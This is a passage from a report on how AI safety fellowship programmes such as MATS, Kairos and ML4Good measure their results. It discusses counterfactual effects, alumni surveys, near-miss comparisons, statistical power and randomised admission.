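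The companies are still taking junior people. OpenAI's fellowship began eight days after it announced the automated intern, and Anthropic is recruiting for January 2027. This is weak evidence about demand in 2029, since a company may run a fellowship for its reputation or to find a few exceptional people. Marta is better placed than a recent graduate, because six years of software engineering should have taught her to recognise bad code. She would still need to learn to recognise when a well-built experiment addresses the wrong question.

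## Whether the programmes work

MATS, Constellation and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* all report that about three-quarters or more of former fellows work in AI safety. These are high rates for a small and crowded field, but they don't show that anyone works in it because of the programmes. If a fellowship admitted the 100 most able and determined of 2,000 applicants and gave them nothing to do for three months, many of them could still find safety jobs.

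A donor needs to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to the fellows and what would have happened to them without the programme. If 80 of those 100 people have safety jobs two years later and 50 would have had one anyway, the programme's effect was 30 more people in safety jobs.

Even those 30 may not all be a gain for the field, because equally good people might have filled their jobs. If the employers had an equally good second choice for 20 of the 30 jobs, the field gained only 10 researchers. This matters most for junior research posts, which are said to attract dozens of qualified applicants. It matters less when a fellow founds an organisation and creates new jobs.

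### A review of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, reviewed what 17 of them publish about their results. She covered most of the programmes in earlier sections, plus others such as LASR Labs and the Horizon Fellowship. She used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

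| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

When programmes mention a counterfactual effect at all, they ask their own participants to estimate it. Thomas-Walters also found that some of the best figures appear only in recruitment posts and donation appeals, where nobody expects a description of the method.

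The review counts Kairos and three programmes that Kairos runs as four of the 17, so it covers fewer than 17 independent organisations. Thomas-Walters also says that every programme rejects a large majority of its applicants, which is probably wrong for AI Safety Camp. Neither weakness affects the zero in the first row.

She could also see only what programmes had made public. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, would prefer an independent evaluation by a capable team, but he thinks it would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. He says that the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. One critic replied that a funder looks for the best grants available, which is different from measuring what a programme caused.

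Funders seem impressed by these programmes. After two years at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Hazell wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that their return had especially surprised him once he looked at the numbers. Coefficient Giving says it judged a group of career programmes, mostly in Europe, by how many high-impact career moves they could bring about for their budget. If a funder using such a measure also counts moves that would have happened anyway, it rewards programmes for admitting the people who need them least.

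Kairos, the most expensive recent case, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. It reports a "shallow retrospective" that found around 80 people working full-time at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each one by hand. Kairos calls 80 a conservative count, which is fair, since the search will have missed some people and the bar for a core organisation was high. But it gives no total number of participants, and SPAR alone has had hundreds of mentees a round, so readers can't work out a success rate.

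Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 got their jobs mainly because of its programmes. It cites surveys from before and after each programme, and people who had no contact with any other AI safety programme. The second reason gives some support to the claim, because another programme is less likely to explain how these people got their jobs, but they might still have found them without Kairos.

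Thomas-Walters also noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, one of the least funded, paid for an outside assessment and published it in full, while BlueDot gives no method for its claim that 25% of graduates get impactful roles. Kidd replied that the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that MATS, the best-funded of the group, publishes a lot. He is probably right about the camp's reason, but it isn't reassuring, because it means programmes mostly produce evidence when they can't get funding without it.

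### What MATS alumni report

MATS has published more than most programmes, but 46% of alumni responded to its 2024 survey. Of the 72 who did, MATS reports that 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job (49%) or independently (29%). If none of the roughly 85 who didn't respond were doing such work, the true rate would be about 36%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true rate could be well below 78%.

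The same share, 78%, said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so this must be a share of those who had. It also combines two very different answers. Suppose half of the 78% said "possibly", meaning a 30% chance, and half said "probably", meaning 70%. MATS would then have caused about 39% of the publications, half of what the 78% figure suggests. That would still be a large effect, if alumni can judge what would have happened without the programme. Most of these publications were not conference papers, and the most common kind was a LessWrong post.

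In the survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important number in it, because people willing to do three months of unpaid research are the ones most likely to have entered the field anyway. But some may have been willing to work unpaid because no one else would mentor them, which would make them less likely to have entered the field without MATS. Alumni also answered after learning how useful MATS had been to them, and some had savings or a job to return to.

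At the start of its winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked fellows what they would have done if they had not joined. About 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else. So more than a third expected to do alignment research that winter anyway, most of them without a mentor, and for this group MATS mainly changed how much help they had.

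The anonymous selection analysis treats the later, 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni as an upper limit on the programme's effect. One table in the analysis shows all 18 respondents from the most recent group working at a leading AI company and 94% working at an AI safety organisation. Unless those categories overlap almost completely, the table contains a coding error. According to the analysis, alumni also credited contacts and a stronger CV ahead of skills, but in its table the most common single answer was better research or technical skill, chosen by 32 people. A stronger CV was chosen by 30, professional connections by 24 and a mentor's reference by 21.

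Alumni also reported some harm. One said that leaving to do unrelated research had slightly strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another felt afterwards that they had no place in the AI safety community, and became less involved.

Surveys also let several programmes claim the same success. In the MATS survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp counts both of Apollo's co-founders among its alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a donor who adds up their results will count Apollo twice.

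### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Programmes could compare their fellows with applicants they already know of who narrowly missed a place. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes these near misses as people who would have been a good fit but for whom there was no room. The people on MATS's waiting list are an obvious example. If near misses are almost as good as the last people admitted, their later careers show roughly how the last people admitted would have fared without a place.

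Some evidence suggests that early judgements of candidates are unreliable. When a senior researcher rated 60 juniors again years later, individual ratings often changed by more than a point out of ten. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that a student group's scores didn't predict how involved its fellows later became. Range restriction may explain part of this, because in two rounds the group took only about 15 of the 37 or 40 people it interviewed. That explanation is weaker for the spring rounds, when it took most of the 22 people interviewed, though these numbers are very small.

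Still, near misses are probably a little weaker on average than fellows, so a plain comparison will overstate the programme's effect. Regression discontinuity can correct for this. For example, a programme might score every applicant, admit the top 60 and later look up the next 60. If 70% of the fellows and 50% of the near misses work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the raw difference is 20 points.

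The evaluator now sorts each group by score. Among near misses, the job rate rises from 45% at the bottom to 55% just below the admission line. Among fellows, it rises from 65% just above the line to 75% at the top. Applicants just above and just below the line had almost the same score, so the 10-point jump between them is the programme's effect at the line. The other 10 points of the raw difference arise because the programme admitted stronger people.

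Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used this method for the Dutch grants. It assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff, and in particular that staff didn't move favoured applicants above it. Thomas-Walters suggests using full-time work on AI safety after 18 months as the main outcome and publications as the second, because an evaluator can look up both without a survey. MATS already tracks its alumni's publications, and *Do application features predict post-program publications?* draws on that tracker, which has 584 entries. Someone would have to run the same searches for the applicants MATS rejected.

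Past applicants gave their details to get a place, so a programme would need fresh consent or a documented legal reason to use those details in a study. Whoever decides which jobs count as safety jobs shouldn't know which applicants were admitted. The programme should also publish its definitions before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it could run the analysis privately and release it only if the results were good.

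MATS would be harder to study than the invented programme because its mentors choose their own fellows, so the final stage has no single cut-off. Its central score has one, but most people just above it don't get a place. If 5% of them get one, a programme that raises a fellow's chance of a job by 20 percentage points would raise the average chance for everyone just above the cut-off by only one point, which no realistic study could detect.

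Many near misses apply again after a rejection, and others go to a different fellowship. If fellowships raise job rates by 20 points and 40% of near misses soon get into an equally good one, comparing fellows with near misses will show a difference of only 12 points. That smaller number may be the right one for a donor deciding whether to fund more places at one programme, but it would mislead anyone asking whether fellowships as a whole are useful.

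Rejection can also change people. Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) describes research on more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes, which found that early-career researchers who narrowly miss out are often cited more than those funded at the first attempt. The comparison may leave out people who gave up after a rejection, which would make the remaining near misses look better. In AI safety, if rejection drives good people out of the field, part of the gap between fellows and near misses reflects harm from rejection rather than help from the programme.

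One neighbouring programme, the careers fellowship Future Academy, did assess a control group. It cost about $11,000 per fellow, and it estimated its cost at around $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution", which implies slightly more than one contribution per fellow. That seems generous, and the programme's staff warned that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

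### Why one cohort is too small

With 60 people in each group, the raw difference of 20 points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 37. The programme probably did better than nothing, but the evaluator can't tell a small benefit from an enormous one. If the true difference were 10 points, a study of this size would usually miss it. The table assumes job rates of 60% and 50%, and that the study happens to measure the difference exactly right:

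| People in each group | 95% interval around 10 points | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −8 to 28 | 20% |
| 120 | −3 to 23 | 35% |
| 240 | 1 to 19 | 60% |
| 385 | 3 to 17 | 80% |
| 500 | 4 to 16 | 89% |

These figures are for the plain comparison. Regression discontinuity needs more people, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a high score, and nearly everyone with a high score was admitted. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the admission cutoff, it needs about four times as many people, or roughly 1,540 in each group, for an 80% chance of finding a 10-point effect.

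ARENA takes about 30 people a round, so it would need 13 rounds even for the plain comparison. That is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data. But a pooled study gives an average, so a very good programme could hide a useless one. Programmes would also have to agree on what counts as a safety job, which each now defines differently. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

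Kairos could make pooling easier. It is testing Talent Commons, a database that holds information about participants and job applicants with their consent, and hopes to use it later to track what programmes achieve. Kairos may not need to wait for the others, though. Its SPAR programme received 6,000 applications in its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 mentees, enough to compare accepted applicants with near misses without pooling. Since each SPAR mentor chooses a team, the natural near misses would be the people each mentor liked next best.

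A small study that finds no clear effect could do harm if readers take it as proof that the programme failed. With 60 people in each group and an observed difference of five percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to 23 points, which is consistent with either a useless programme or an excellent one.

### The argument about random admission

A lottery would avoid most of these difficulties. In an online discussion of the review, one participant suggested that MATS choose a single intake at random from its best applicants, then follow both those admitted and those turned away for several years. Any later difference between the two groups too large to be due to chance would come from the programme.

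Kidd objects mainly because MATS doesn't pay its mentors. The best mentors volunteer because they get to work with the best people, and MATS can't make them take anyone else. Weaker matches would waste mentors' time, the field's scarcest resource, when he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. He also says the results he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading research roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

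These are good reasons to be careful with a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. As Thomas-Walters pointed out in her reply, looking up what happened to people MATS rejected in 2024 wouldn't change who any mentor works with. The 18-month delay also matters less, because it has already passed for those applicants. Kairos now thinks the most promising people in its programmes start contributing within about 5 to 9 months, so even a new cohort might give some early results within a year.

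MATS could also use a lottery for a few places instead of a whole intake. A mentor with one place left could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could toss a coin. If the mentor has no preference, choosing at random sacrifices almost nothing in the quality of the intake. It sacrifices more when mentors can rank applicants reliably, but in that case the applicants who narrowly missed out are also clearly weaker than the fellows, so comparing the two groups without a lottery is less trustworthy.

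Some participants thought it unfair that the top applicant in a round could lose a place by chance. Others replied that selection already involves a lot of luck, and that a programme could announce the draw in advance and give those who lost it a certificate confirming they had been good enough. For Marta, that certificate would be worth more than a rejection letter, because it would show the next mentor that someone had wanted her.

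Kidd himself tried to make the case for trials. He wrote that MATS might be choosing fellows badly without knowing it, and that a panel of experts could judge the fellows' final research to avoid waiting years for an answer. He still doubted that the results of a trial would justify running one.

### Speed, exceptional fellows and screening

Much of the disagreement is about what the programmes are for. Kidd says that MATS puts more emphasis on getting people into the field faster than on converting people who would otherwise do something else. He thinks a junior researcher's realistic alternative to MATS is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

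In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. An evaluator could check claims like these by comparing how long fellows and near misses took to get their first safety job. This would reveal a one-year head start, for example, even if every near miss eventually got a safety job.

Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, objected that near-miss studies focus on the wrong people. In his experience, the best three participants in a bootcamp of, say, 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing applicants just above and below the admission line provides little information about those three. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the line.

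Her reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a small effect on an exceptional researcher can be worth more than a large effect on an average one. If one person's career would be worth ten times another's, raising the first person's chance of entering the field by 3 points is worth more than raising the second's by 20. She accepts that her method can't determine whether a programme should exist at all. But it can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, which is often the decision they face.

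The objection also depends on selectors knowing in advance who the exceptional people are. The ML4Good worker said that nobody near the bottom of the admitted group had ever turned out to be among the best. But in the ratings of 60 juniors, neither of the two who later looked strongest had stood out at first, and people like that could easily fall just below an admissions cutoff.

Employers may benefit even if a programme changes nobody's career. A hiring manager who sees a fellowship on an application knows that someone competent has already assessed the candidate, which saves time. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. When they hire a former fellow, she would also ask who the other finalists were and what they would have done without this candidate. Their answers would begin to show whether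 someone equally good would otherwise have filled the job. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on that question.

If the fellowship helps mostly by screening candidates, a paid work test might do nearly as well without taking three months of a mentor's time. The fellowship would also do little for people like Marta, who would have to pass the same screen to get in.

ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded to the review by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It says the assessment gives the survey's response rate and the full cost per outcome, states its caveats, and uses measures ML4Good chose before sending the survey. ML4Good also tries to estimate results for people who didn't reply. The assessment has no comparison group, though ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort. As of early October 2026, no AI safety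 programme appears to have published results with a comparison group.

ML4Good is well placed to compare its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected. It interviews about 40 people for each bootcamp and accepts around 20, so the two groups would be about the same size. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points either way. Pooling the dozen bootcamps it runs in a year would put about 240 people in each group, enough for a better-than-even chance of detecting a 10-point difference.
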